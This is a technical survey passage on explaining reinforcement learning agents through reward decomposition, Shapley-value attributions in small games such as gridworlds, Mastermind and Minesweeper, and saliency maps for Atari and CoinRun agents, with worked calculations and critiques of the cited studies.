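Reward decomposition needs a reward that splits into meaningful parts and an agent that learns a value for each. The method used to learn those values also matters. An earlier method, hybrid reward architecture (HRA), calculates each part's value as if the agent will go on to do whatever is best for that part alone. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested HRA in a grid with gold, treasure, cliffs and a monster. Just below the treasure, the agent kept walking into a wall. HRA calculated the value for gold as if the agent would go back for the gold, and the value for treasure as if it would take the treasure. Walking into the wall therefore seemed to keep both options open, while taking the treasure would end the episode.

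The agent chose actions by adding up the parts of its estimate, so those parts correctly explained why it walked into the wall. But they were badly wrong as a forecast of its rewards, because it never collected the gold. An explanation of an estimate can therefore account for an agent's behavior and still mislead readers about its performance.

Juozapaitis and colleagues avoid this by making every part assume the same next action, the one with the highest total value. They prove that each part then converges to its correct value under the optimal policy. The proof applies to agents that store values in a table and try every action in every state infinitely often. It doesn't cover neural networks, although a neural network version of their method came close to the correct values in the same grid.

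They also looked at LunarLander, where the standard reward includes shaping terms for speed, angle and distance from the landing pad. These terms accounted for most of the agent's decisions, even near the ground, where the researchers expected the crash penalty to matter most. According to the shaping theorem, if the shaping were truly potential-based and the estimates were accurate, the shaping part would have the same value, −Φ(s), for every action, so it would cancel out when comparing two actions. Either the shaping terms did not meet the theorem's conditions, in which case the designers may have changed the task by accident, or the network's estimates for them were wrong. A single value for each action would not have revealed either problem.

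The parts exposed another error in the HRA agent. The network gave large positive values to some penalties that can only be negative. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this to the training program's optimizer, which produced small positive values early on that later updates amplified.

### Splitting the value by time

In *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) split a value by when the agent expects each reward. Their network outputs the expected reward for each of the next N steps, plus one number for all later rewards.

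In their example, a drone can go down and collect four coins worth 1 point each, or go up and reach a treasure chest worth 4. With a discount factor of 0.95, going down has a value of 3.52 and going up 3.26. The separate steps show where the gap comes from:

| Step | Down | Up | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0 | +0.95 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0 | +0.90 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0 | +0.86 |
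| 5 | 0.81 | 3.26 | −2.45 |
| Total | 3.52 | 3.26 | +0.26 |

Without discounting, both routes are worth 4 points, so the drone goes down only because the coins come sooner. Splitting the reward by type would show that one route yields coins and the other treasure, but it wouldn't show that the drone chooses between them because of timing.

Towers and colleagues prove that the parts add up to the ordinary action value, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. They also note that the parts cannot be recovered from the total, since many different sequences have the same total. In their experiments, a network trained only to get the total right did not learn the correct parts, so they trained each part separately against the next step's predictions.

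In the Atari game Seaquest, the agent expected a reward slightly sooner if it fired immediately than if it did nothing, and after that the two forecasts were the same. The agent would probably fire a moment later anyway, so little depended on the choice. In Space Invaders, the agent expected a reward every eight or nine steps. The first two appeared as sharp peaks in the forecast, while later ones spread over several steps because their timing was less certain. If rewards are always 0 or 1, the expected reward at each step is also the probability of getting a reward at that step. With other rewards, an expected reward of 0.5 could mean a certain half point or an even chance of a whole point.

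The forecast contains only rewards and times, so the viewer has to know the game to guess that a peak means a destroyed alien. It also gets longer as the agent looks further ahead. Towers and colleagues shorten it by grouping several steps together, which makes the timing less exact.

An explanation can split a value by time or by type of reward and also give credit to features. The parts add up to the whole, so by the linearity axiom a feature's Shapley values for the parts add up to its Shapley value for the whole. An engineer could learn that a low battery reading lowers the robot's estimate mainly through rewards expected much later. Towers and colleagues did something similar with saliency maps in Breakout. The ball mattered most to the reward expected one step ahead, and the remaining bricks mattered more to the reward expected 40 steps ahead.

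Towers and colleagues started with existing DQN agents and trained new networks to imitate them while learning the separate parts of each total value. The new agents played about as well, scoring 399 in Breakout compared with 387 for the original, and their total values were close to the original ones. But the original network had only totals, and two networks can produce the same totals from different parts. The forecasts therefore explain the new agent's choices, and an engineer who wants to apply them to the old agent has to assume that its totals are made up of the same expected rewards at the same times.

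## Calculations in small games

In a game with few states, a program can calculate all three explanations exactly by going through every state and every set of known features. One exact example can refute a general claim, such as the claim that a feature that gets no credit for the value estimate also gets none for performance. Beechey and colleagues calculated examples like this in gridworlds, board games and a simulated taxi.

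### A gridworld in full

The gridworld in which an uninformed agent keeps trying to go north has two columns and four rows. Both squares in the top row are goals, and the square directly above the bottom left corner is missing. State 1 is the bottom left square, state 2 is the bottom right, and states 3 and 4 are above state 2. The agent never visits the fifth state, which is just below the left-hand goal.

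Each episode starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. The best policy is to go east from state 1 and north from everywhere else. With the parcel robot's rewards, states 1 to 4 have values of 6, 7, 8 and 9. The agent passes through state 1 in half of its episodes and through the other three states in all of them, so it spends 1/7 of its time in state 1 and 2/7 in each of the others.

Beechey and colleagues work through the expected return from state 1. The same visit frequencies also give the other two explanations:

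| What is known in state 1 | Probability of going east | Expected return | Estimated return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/7 | 0 | 7.71 |
| x only | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| y only | 1/3 | 4 | 6.67 |
| Both | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Credit of x | +0.76 | +4 | −1.19 |
| Credit of y | +0.10 | +2 | −0.52 |

States 1 and 2 have the same y coordinate, and the agent is in state 2 twice as often as in state 1, so an agent that knows only y goes east with probability 1/3. The return is the 7 points the agent can expect from state 2 minus the average number of turns it spends in state 1. This gives 7 − 3 = 4 if it knows y and 7 − 7 = 0 if it knows nothing.

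The estimates are weighted averages of the four values. An observer who knows nothing about the agent's position would estimate (6 + 2 × 7 + 2 × 8 + 2 × 9)/7 = 7.71. An observer who knows only y would estimate (6 + 2 × 7)/3 = 6.67.

With two features there are only two orders in which they can become known. The credit of x is the average of what it adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes after y:

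$$\phi_x^{\text{east}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(1 - \tfrac{1}{7}) + (1 - \tfrac{1}{3})\bigr] = 0.76$$

$$\phi_x^{\text{return}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(6 - 0) + (6 - 4)\bigr] = 4$$

$$\phi_x^{\text{estimate}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(6 - 7.71) + (6 - 6.67)\bigr] = -1.19$$

For y, the three calculations are ½(1/3 − 1/7) = 0.10, ½(4 − 0) = 2 and ½(6.67 − 7.71) = −0.52. Each has only one term because y adds nothing once x is known.

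Knowing x helps the agent choose the right move and raises its return, but it lowers the estimate because state 1 is the square furthest from a goal. Someone who saw only the −1.19 might conclude that the x coordinate made the agent perform worse.

### When knowing more lowers the return

In state 2, the correct move is north. If the agent moves east, it hits the wall, loses a point and stays in state 2.

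| What is known in state 2 | Probability of going north | Expected return | Estimated return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6/7 | 6.83 | 7.71 |
| x only | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| y only | 2/3 | 6.5 | 6.67 |
| Both | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Credit of x | +0.24 | +0.33 | +0.31 |
| Credit of y | −0.10 | −0.17 | −1.02 |

An agent that knows nothing goes north six times out of seven, since north is the correct move in most of the places it visits. If it learns only that it is in the bottom row, it has to allow for being in state 1, where the correct move is east. Its probability of going north drops to 2/3, and it needs an average of 1.5 attempts to leave instead of 7/6, so it does worse with this true information than with none.

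The ranking of the coordinates by size also changes between the columns. Coordinate x matters more than y for the move and the return, but y matters over three times as much as x for the estimate.

### Hiding a coordinate in one state or everywhere

These calculations hide a coordinate only while the agent is in the state under study. In 2023, Beechey and colleagues also defined a version that hides it in every state. Applied to the same gridworld, the two definitions give these credits for expected return:

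| State | x, hidden in one state | x, hidden everywhere | y, hidden in one state | y, hidden everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4 | +4.5 | +2 | +2 |
| 2 | +0.33 | +0.5 | −0.17 | 0 |
| 3 | +0.08 | +0.17 | +0.08 | +0.17 |
| 4 | +0.08 | +0.08 | +0.08 | +0.08 |
| Average over visits | +0.71 | +0.86 | +0.29 | +0.36 |

Knowing only y adds a third of a move in state 2. If the agent has y throughout the trip, this is offset by savings of a sixth of a move in each of states 3 and 4, where y is enough to identify the right action. An engineer deciding whether to fit a sensor would want to count these later savings, but they would be a distraction in an explanation of what happened at one junction.

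The 2023 paper gives the averages for the everywhere version as 1.43 for x and 0.64 for y, but its definition gives 0.86 and 0.36. Swapping the visit frequencies of states 1 and 2 reproduces the printed numbers, so the error is probably a swap of those frequencies. The average for x is larger than the average for y in both cases.

### A constant policy and a constant value

Beechey and colleagues built a simpler grid, Gridworld-A, with two columns, three rows and goals along the top. North is the best action everywhere. An agent that always goes north does not need to know its coordinates, so neither x nor y gets any credit for its action or its return.

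The value estimate, by contrast, depends only on y. The two bottom squares have a value of 8 and the two above them a value of 9, so an observer who knows neither coordinate would estimate 8.5. Learning that the agent is in the bottom row lowers this to 8, whether or not the observer already knows x. The y coordinate's contribution is therefore −0.5 in the bottom row and +0.5 in the row above. If the parcel robot worked in this grid, its owner could remove the y sensor without changing any deliveries, even though y explains all the variation in the value estimates.

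In Tic-Tac-Toe the result is the opposite. The agent plays X against an opponent that uses minimax, a method that looks ahead to the end of the game and assumes both sides play their best moves. A loss earns −1 and a draw 0, and the agent can never win. If it plays optimally, every game is a draw, so every position has a value of 0 and all nine squares get zero credit for the value estimate.

In the position that Beechey and colleagues examine, the agent must block a line. The performance explanation picks out the two squares that the opponent has marked. Without seeing them, the agent might play elsewhere and lose. A developer with only the value explanation would learn nothing from it.

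The two games show that a feature can matter for the estimate but not for the return, or the reverse, so its importance for one can't be inferred from its importance for the other. The researchers chose these games because they are extreme cases. Most problems have neither a constant policy nor a constant value.

### Credit for a good action and a bad one

A feature's effect on behavior can also differ from its effect on performance, partly because the feature may raise the probability of both a good action and a bad one. The 2025 paper illustrates this with a grid of four squares, which the agent moves around clockwise. The two features are the square's number and color. Squares 3 and 4 are both green, but the agent goes north from square 3 and west from square 4.

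In square 3, the number gets a credit of +0.625 for going north and −0.375 for going west. The color gets +0.125 for each, because an agent that knows only that its square is green is equally likely to go north or west. A reader who looked only at the credits for north, the correct action, would miss that the color also pushes the agent towards west.

This affects the return in Gridworld-C, a five-state grid from the 2023 paper. In state 5, x gets more credit than y for the best action, north, but the two get equal credit for the return because x also makes the worst action, east, more likely. In state 2, they get equal credit for the best action, but y gets more for the return because x on its own makes the worst action, west, more likely. As with the weighted sum over actions described earlier, the effect on the return depends on every action whose probability changes.

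### Three guesses in Mastermind

Beechey and colleagues follow one game of Mastermind from beginning to end. The hidden code is AA, AB, BA or BB, and the agent has three guesses. After each guess, a position clue gives the number of letters in the right place, and a misplaced clue gives the number of correct letters in the wrong place. A wrong guess earns −1 and the right one earns 0.

The code in this game is AB, and the agent guesses AA, BA and then AB. The rules and the agent's policy determine how much credit there is to share out at each stage:

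| Guess | Probability of this guess, from knowing nothing to everything | Expected return | Estimated return |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.5 to 1 | −1 to −1 | −0.625 to −1 |
| BA | 0.25 to 1 | −1.125 to −0.5 | −0.625 to −0.5 |
| AB | 0.125 to 1 | −0.875 to 0 | −0.625 to 0 |

The board is empty at the start, so any feature in the row for the first guess is enough to show that the game has just begun, which is the only time the agent guesses AA. These features get positive credit for the guess and negative credit for the estimate, because the agent has the most mistakes still to make. They get no credit for the return, because every opening guess leads to an average of one mistake and the agent would do equally well if it opened at random.

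After AA, the position clue is 1, so the code must be AB or BA. The misplaced clue is always 0 after AA, so it gives no information about the code. Suppose the agent knows that AA is its only guess so far but cannot see the position clue. It would guess BA two thirds of the time and BB one third of the time, for an expected return of −0.83. Seeing the clue rules out BB and raises the expected return to −0.5.

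The same clue lowers an observer's estimate from −0.33 to −0.5, because seeing a 1 rules out a position clue of 0, which would have revealed the code as BB and led to no further mistakes. Averaged over all the orders, the position clue's value is about +0.38 for the guess, +0.41 for the return and −0.06 for the estimate.

At the last stage, the earlier guesses and clues leave AB as the only possible code. The features that identify the code get positive credit in all three explanations. The credits for the guess and the return are identical. On the final guess, the agent gets 0 if it chooses AB and −1 otherwise, so its expected return is the probability of choosing AB minus 1, and subtracting a constant doesn't change Shapley values. The credits for the estimate are also positive because having identified the code is one of the best positions the agent can be in.

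Within one short game, the features that matter for behavior start with no effect on the return and end with exactly the same effect on it as on behavior. An engineer who compared the explanations only at the last guess would have good reason to think one of them was enough.

### Minesweeper

Minesweeper is the largest of these examples, with about 175,000 states. The board has 16 squares, two of which hide mines, and opening either of those two ends the game with a penalty. An opened square shows how many mines are next to it. The features are the 16 squares, each either unopened or showing a number. Beechey and colleagues estimated the returns by playing out many games, so the performance explanation is approximate, unlike the gridworld results.

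Beechey and colleagues examined two consecutive positions. In the first, the clues already on the board reveal one mine, and the other could be in either of two places. The best move is to open the square at (4, 2), because the number under it will show where the second mine is. This square gets by far the most credit for performance and a large credit for the action. They attribute this to the clue under the square. But the agent can't see that clue yet, so the credit must be for the square being unopened. In the next position, the clue is visible, identifies both mines, and itself gets high credit.

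In the value explanation, by contrast, opened squares raise the estimate and unopened squares lower it, since a board with more unopened squares usually leaves more doubt about where the mines are. The explanation shows how far the game has progressed but not which square the agent needs.

When Beechey and colleagues checked the unopened mine squares, they also found an exception. In the earlier position, the mine at (3, 2) does not lower the return, although seeing it unopened makes the agent more likely to open that square. They found that seeing it unopened raised the probability of opening (4, 2), the best move, by much more.

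### The taxi and the danger of a single order

In the taxi problem, the agent has to collect a passenger and drive them to a destination. Its features are its own x and y coordinates, the passenger's location and the destination. Before the pick-up, the passenger's location gets a large positive credit for performance, as one would expect, but the destination gets a negative credit. Beechey and colleagues explain that an agent that knows the destination but not the passenger's location becomes more likely to set off for the destination too soon.

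In their 2025 correction, Beechey and colleagues said that the argument for the swapped coordinate results had considered only some of the combinations of features. The argument started from a taxi whose x is known to be 4 but whose y is unknown. In one of the five possible squares, the taxi would try to pick up the passenger, so knowing y removes the risk of a pick-up in the wrong place. That seemed to justify giving y more credit than x.

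The argument was sound for an agent that learns x and then y, but a Shapley value averages over every order, and a feature can have the opposite effect in other orders. For example, if the position clue in Mastermind is the first thing an observer learns, it raises the estimated return from −0.63 to −0.33, because it shows that the opening guess has already been made. If the observer learns it last, it lowers the estimate from −0.33 to −0.5. These effects partly cancel in the average over all orders, which gives the clue a credit of −0.06, yet an explanation based on either effect alone would sound convincing.

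### How far the examples reach

The calculations in the gridworlds, Tic-Tac-Toe and Mastermind show that no general rule converts one explanation into another without further information. The games' small size doesn't affect this conclusion, but their size and selection matter a great deal when estimating how often the explanations disagree in problems people care about. The researchers who developed the method chose the games, some of them because the explanations would disagree.

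The Gridworld-D example is less open to this objection. Beechey and colleagues placed its obstacles and goal at random, so they could not have designed the layout to produce their result. The ten-by-ten grid has 20 obstacles, which leaves 80 usable squares. They plotted the credits for return against those for the value estimate in every state and found a persistent difference. But this is only one grid, and the plot doesn't compare either explanation with behavior.

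The 2025 paper also contains a game in which one explanation does predict another. The agent rolls two dice and may re-roll either, both or neither. After each decision the game ends with probability 0.5, and the agent earns 1 point if the dice then add up to 10 or more. The best policy keeps fives and sixes. When the dice show a 3 and a 6, the explanation of the estimated return gives the 3 a credit of −0.22 and the 6 a credit of +0.23. In all 36 states, a die gets negative credit exactly when the agent re-rolls it.

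Beechey and colleagues suggest that value explanations might therefore help an agent decide which features to change. This also works in parts of the five-state gridworld. In state 1, x has the most negative credit, and the agent changes it by going east. In state 2, y has the negative credit, and the agent changes it by going north. The rule fails in state 4, just below the goal, where y has a credit of +1.14, the highest of any coordinate in the grid, but the best move is still to change y.

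A separate weakness is the researchers' standard for a good explanation. They report that their explanations ["match and supplement human intuition"](#) in a variety of problems.

That phrase comes from Beechey and colleagues' abstract summarizing the 2023 work. A reader can check the intuition by hand in a grid of five squares, but almost nobody can in Minesweeper. In the taxi problem, a result with the wrong labels still seemed intuitive.

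### Learning the explanations instead of calculating them

Exact calculation soon becomes impractical. One explanation requires a pass over all S states for every subset of the n features, so the work grows with 2ⁿ × S. In Minesweeper, that is about 11 billion terms. FastSVERL, which Beechey and Şimşek presented at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, instead trains neural networks to approximate the result.

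For behavior, one network receives a state with some features replaced by a value that never occurs in the game. It learns to predict the agent's action probabilities from the remaining features. Its best prediction is the average needed for the characteristic function, by the least-squares result described earlier. A network for value estimates works the same way.

Another network then learns the credits themselves. For a characteristic function w, training adjusts the credits φ to minimize

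$$\mathbb{E}_K\Bigl[\bigl(w(K) - w(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in K}\phi_i\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

The credits of any set of known features should add up, as nearly as possible, to the change that those features produce together. If the program samples the sets K with the right frequencies and makes the credits of all the features add up to the full change, the solution is the Shapley values. Once trained, the network gives the credits for any state in a single step.

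Return is the hardest target because hiding a feature changes what the agent does, and the consequences may take many moves to appear. Each combination of a state and a set of known features defines a different policy with its own expected return. Even a version of Mastermind with 53 states and eight features has 53 × 256 = 13,568 such policies. Beechey and Şimşek train one network for all of them by giving it the state under study and the known features as extra inputs. The network learns by temporal-difference updates, so it trains partly on its own estimates, and it relies on the behavior network to determine how the agent would act. Beechey and Şimşek prove that the networks for behavior and value estimates reach the right answer under ideal conditions, but they have no such proof for the return network.

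They compared the approximations with exact results in that 53-state game, Mastermind-222, which allows only two guesses. The mean squared error fell below 0.01 for the behavior averages, the expected returns and the credits for return. Networks that depended on other approximations were less accurate than those trained on exact inputs. A mean squared error of 0.01 means a typical error of 0.1, which is small compared with a credit of 4 but as large as the credit of y for going east in the gridworld.

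In a version with over 100,000 states, exact results were available for behavior and value estimates but not for return. The evidence that the return explanations are accurate therefore comes from Mastermind-222 and the small gridworld.

Beechey and Şimşek also tried drawing one matching state at random each time and letting the errors average out during training. This removes the need to train a network to predict the average over matching states. For behavior in Mastermind-222, it halved the total training time and gave credits as accurate as those learned from exact averages. It saved little time for return, where most of the computation goes into learning the returns themselves.

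### Convergence without a correct answer to compare

The largest games are versions of Mastermind with four-letter codes, an alphabet of three letters and up to six guesses. The biggest of them has 36 features and at least 2.8 × 10¹¹ states. For behavior, the averaging network settled after about 1.2 million training updates and the credit network after about 0.7 million. Both networks needed a similar number of updates in a game with several thousand times fewer states.

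Beechey and Şimşek acknowledge that the networks settling does not show that they are right, because nobody can calculate the exact credits in games of this size. The averaging network should never reach zero error, because no average can match all the states it covers, so its final error doesn't measure how close it came to the true average. The credit network can have a low error and still be wrong, because it learns to explain the averaging network's output, including its mistakes. The network that learns the expected returns did not converge to a fixed error, and the researchers stopped training it after a set number of updates.

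Beechey and Şimşek also present one position from the largest game as a plausible example. The agent has guessed AACA, CCCC, CBCC and BCCC, and is about to guess CCCB, the correct code. The learned explanation gives most of the credit to the three most recent guesses and almost none to AACA. They call that first guess redundant, since the others show that the code consists of three Cs and a B.

The later guesses do show that, but they leave two possible codes, CCBC and CCCB. Only the clues for AACA (one letter in the right place, none misplaced) rule out CCBC. The low credit could still be correct if, in the games this agent plays, the later guesses already imply what the first clue was. It could also result from an error in one of the networks. An exact calculation would settle the matter, but it would need about 10²² terms.

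## Experiments on trained neural networks

Exact calculation is impossible for an agent that plays Atari games from the screen. Even a shrunken frame of 80 by 80 pixels has 6,400 features, compared with 36 in the largest version of Mastermind. Researchers who study such agents mostly use saliency maps, which mark the parts of the input that a network's output is most sensitive to. They can compare a map for the policy with one for the value estimate. To test whether either map is a guide to performance, they have to change the game, the network or the agent's actions and measure the effect on the score.

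### How to make a saliency map

The simplest maps use gradients. For each pixel, a program calculates how fast the output would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. It can do this for all the pixels in one backward pass through the network. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) found such maps hard to interpret, because following the gradient tends to lead to images that the game would never show.

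They blurred one small region of the frame at a time instead. If I is the original frame and I′ is the frame with a blur around one point, the scores for that point are

$$S_\pi = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I') \rVert^2 \qquad S_v = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl(\hat v(I) - \hat v(I')\bigr)^2$$

Here $\pi_u$ is the list of raw scores that the network converts into action probabilities, and $\hat v$ is its value estimate. Repeating the calculation at every fifth pixel in each direction gives a map. Blurring the ball in Pong makes its position less certain, whereas a gray square would add a new shape to the screen.

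A map like this can miss features that a Shapley value would pick up, because researchers blur only one region at a time. Suppose the car in the road-sign example can use either the arrow or the distance. If a researcher blurred only one of them, the car would still turn right, so the map would mark neither, although each has a Shapley value of 0.25. Squaring the difference also removes its sign, so a reader can't tell whether a region made an action more or less likely.

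Neither formula includes the return. The researchers blur a frame and record the outputs without letting the agent act on the blurred frame. The second map therefore explains a value estimate, and neither map explains how well the agent performs.

### Value and advantage in a racing game

Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made an early comparison using gradient maps. Their network calculates action values in two streams. One outputs a single number V for the state, and the other outputs an advantage A for each action, which measures how good the action is relative to the others. The network combines them as follows:

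$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + \Bigl[A(s,a) - \tfrac{1}{n}\sum_{a'} A(s,a')\Bigr]$$

The sum covers all n actions. Without the subtraction, the network could move any constant from one stream to the other and still output the same action values, so neither stream would have a clear meaning. The subtraction makes V the average of the action values. If the parcel robot's values are 7 for left and 5 for right, V is 6 and the adjusted advantages are +1 and −1. But the true value of the state is 7 if the robot always turns left, so even the "value" stream does not output exactly the state's value.

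Wang and colleagues made maps for Enduro, a game about overtaking other cars. The value stream's map marked the score and the road, especially the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage stream's map marked a car immediately in front but was nearly blank when there were no cars close ahead, because steering then made almost no difference.

This fits the theory of reward shaping, since shaping would change V but not the adjusted advantages. But the evidence is two moments from one game, which the researchers chose to illustrate a new type of network. They didn't measure how often the two maps differ.

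### Actor and critic in Atari games

Greydanus and colleagues compared the actor and the critic in agents that used one network for both, with shared layers and separate outputs for the actor's action probabilities and the critic's value estimate. They trained agents on Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders until the agents played better than people, then watched videos of the games with the saliency maps drawn on top.

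In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel through one side, so that the ball bounces behind the wall and breaks many bricks quickly. At one moment the critic's map was nearly empty. Twenty frames later it marked the far left of the wall, and it continued to for another 70 frames. The trained actor's map mostly marked the ball and paddle, which matter for the next move.

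In Space Invaders, the actor's map marked an alien as the agent began to aim at it, while the critic's map still marked one the agent had just destroyed. The critic's map moved to the new target around the time of the shot, when the reward was close. Greydanus and colleagues report that the regions most important to the actor were generally very different from those most important to the critic. They judged this by eye and gave no figure for the overlap.

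They also tested the maps in a case where they knew the correct answer. They encoded the action an expert agent would choose as a few pixels at the top of the screen, then trained new agents to imitate the expert. Control agents had random pixels in the same place. All the agents scored at least as well as people, and the researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play. But in all three games, the maps highlighted the hint pixels only for agents that had received real hints. A person looking at these maps would expect the score to drop if the hints disappeared, but could not tell from them how far.

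The maps also helped the researchers find a problem with the reward. Their agents played Ms. Pac-Man badly, and the maps showed little response to the ghosts. The researchers then checked the reward function and found that agents got zero for being caught, rather than a penalty.

Their interpretation of the Pong agent is less certain. While the agent was setting up a shot that its opponent could not return, the map highlighted little except the agent's own paddle. They concluded that the agent had learned a fixed sequence of moves that worked against this predictable opponent. But the blur affected only the current frame, and the network also had a memory, so the agent could have been relying on where the ball was a moment earlier.

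### Features that affect every action alike

A DQN agent has no separate actor, so researchers often make a saliency map from its action values. Huber, Limmer and André (2021) point out in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* that these outputs combine the value of the state with the value of acting in it. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) show in *Explain Your Move* how this can mislead a reader.

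In one chess position, the program Stockfish moves a white bishop and traps Black's queen and rook. White's queen has no part in the trap, but removing it from the board makes White's position much worse, which lowers the value of every move, including the bishop move. A method by Iyer and colleagues (2018) scores a piece by how much its removal lowers the value of the chosen move, so it marks White's queen as important.

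Puri and colleagues' method, SARFA, first converts the action values into shares that add up to 1. For the chosen action â, the share is

$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}$$

The specificity term, Δp, measures how much this share falls when the program removes a feature. If the values of all actions fall by the same amount, Δp is zero.

For the relevance term, the program calculates the shares again without the chosen action and measures how much removing the feature changes them. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero if the shares stay the same. A feature's score S combines the two terms using their harmonic mean, which is low if either term is low:

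$$K = \frac{1}{1+D} \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

Suppose the parcel robot can turn left, turn right or wait, with values of 7, 5 and 5. It turns left. Hiding three different features might have these effects:

| Hidden feature | Left | Right | Wait | Fall in value of left | Δp | K | SARFA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery reading | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Left-hand door (open) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.62 |
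| Right-hand door (shut) | 7 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

A map based on the value of turning left would give the battery reading the highest score, even though the robot would turn left without it, whereas SARFA gives the reading a score of zero. Adding a constant to every action value does not change Δp or K, so potential-based shaping would not change a SARFA map.

The relevance term is harder to justify. It lowers the score of the right-hand door because hiding that door changes the value of a different action. But the shut door is why the robot doesn't turn right. Puri and colleagues also want a low score for a pawn whose removal would only make another bishop move better. Someone who asks why Stockfish preferred one bishop move to the other would want to know about the pawn. The term has no effect either when there are only two actions, since the remaining action always has a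 share of 1.

To test SARFA, Puri and colleagues collected 100 chess puzzles, each with one correct move, and asked three strong players to mark the pieces that mattered for that move. SARFA's scores separated the marked pieces from the others with an AUC of 0.92, which roughly means that a marked piece outranked an unmarked one 92% of the time. Both earlier methods did worse. SARFA's AUC stayed at 0.92 when the researchers removed a piece that the players considered unimportant.

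These results measure agreement with chess players, who may overlook a piece that affects the program's calculation. The version of Stockfish used searches through possible moves and scores positions with hand-designed rules, so it isn't a reinforcement learning agent, though the paper shows similar maps for Leela Zero, a trained network. SARFA works by removing pieces, so it can't mark an empty square, even one that the move depends on.

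### Testing a map by changing the game

Researchers often don't check the conclusions they draw from saliency maps. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that relied on these maps. Of those claims, 40 included a proposed explanation of the agent's behavior. Only 3 of the 46 were supported by more direct experimental evidence.

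Atrey and colleagues suggest stating each claim so that an experiment could refute it. The claim should name the objects the saliency map marks, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and the resulting behavior. They tested three such claims using versions of Breakout and Amidar in which they could move any object. Unlike blurring a frame, moving objects produces screens that follow the game's drawing rules.

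The first claim was that a Breakout agent had learned to aim at tunnels, because its map marked one strongly. If so, the map should still have marked the tunnel strongly when the researchers slid the whole brick pattern sideways. Instead, the tunnel became less prominent on the map when they moved it left and more prominent when they moved it right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the original pattern. This dependence on the tunnel's position is good evidence that the agent had not learned to recognize tunnels in general, but the test only compared maps and did not measure where the agent sent the ball.

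Amidar is a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The agent's saliency map often marked the score display as strongly as the player's character, which suggested that the agent was using the score to keep track of its route. The researchers changed the displayed score in four ways, such as holding it fixed or replacing it with random numbers, without changing the game itself. Each change affected the agent's reward, usually because the agent died early, so the agent did depend on the display, as the map had indicated. But the display's saliency followed nearly the same course under every change, which made it a poor guide to how much reward the agent would lose. The correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one of the results was statistically significant.

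The third claim was that the agent watched for enemies close to it. In 1,000 frames of ordinary play, the researchers found no consistent relationship between an enemy's distance and its saliency. One of the five enemies became more salient as it approached, with a correlation of −0.28 between distance and saliency. When the researchers moved that enemy themselves, the correlation was only −0.03, so distance did not produce the pattern seen in ordinary play.

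Huber and colleagues evaluated saliency maps without changing the game. They compared five methods that alter the input, using agents for four Atari games. They tested whether a map depends on what the agent has learned, since a map that looks the same for a network with random weights can't explain that learning. They also tested whether removing the parts of the input that a map ranks highest changes the agent's output. They found that the best method depended on the situation. These tests can show that a map is faithful to the network's output, but even a perfectly faithful map of a value estimate explains only that estimate.

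### Blinding a CoinRun agent

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) tested an explanation by editing the agent. The agent played CoinRun, a game in which it runs and jumps through randomly generated levels, avoiding buzzsaws and enemies, to reach a coin at the end. The coin is the only reward, so the critic's output estimates the probability of finishing the level, slightly discounted for time.

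They first explained this estimate using a middle layer of the network, where they could find patterns of activity that corresponded to objects. They used integrated gradients, which raises the layer's activity from zero to its actual level and adds up each part's effect on the estimate along the way. These contributions sum to the difference between the actual estimate and the estimate with no activity in the layer. Coins usually contributed positively, and buzzsaws and enemies negatively.

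The explanation also exposed errors. At one point the estimate rose from 95% to 98% for a single time step because a curved shape in the background resembled a coin. At another it fell from 94% to 85% because the network mistook the crouching agent for a buzzsaw. Both errors were too brief to affect what the agent did.

The researchers then tried to blind the agent to one kind of object. If v is the pattern of activity that corresponds to buzzsaws, they multiplied the next layer's incoming weights by

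$$P = I - \frac{v v^{\mathsf T}}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves everything unchanged. Subtracting the second term removes any activity in the direction of v and keeps the rest. They tested each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused each failure:

| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
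| Original agent | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blind to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blind to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original agent, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Each edit mainly increased collisions with the intended object. Collisions with enemies moving right also rose, probably because enemies can turn around. The last row shows that the agent hit buzzsaws far more often when it could not see them at all than it did after the first edit. The first edit was therefore only partly successful, and the network must have had other ways to detect buzzsaws.

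The researchers found these patterns by explaining a value estimate, and the patterns mattered for the agent's behavior and performance. But the actor and critic shared the layer that the researchers edited, so the edit removed information from both. The result therefore doesn't show that the value estimate guided the agent's jumps.

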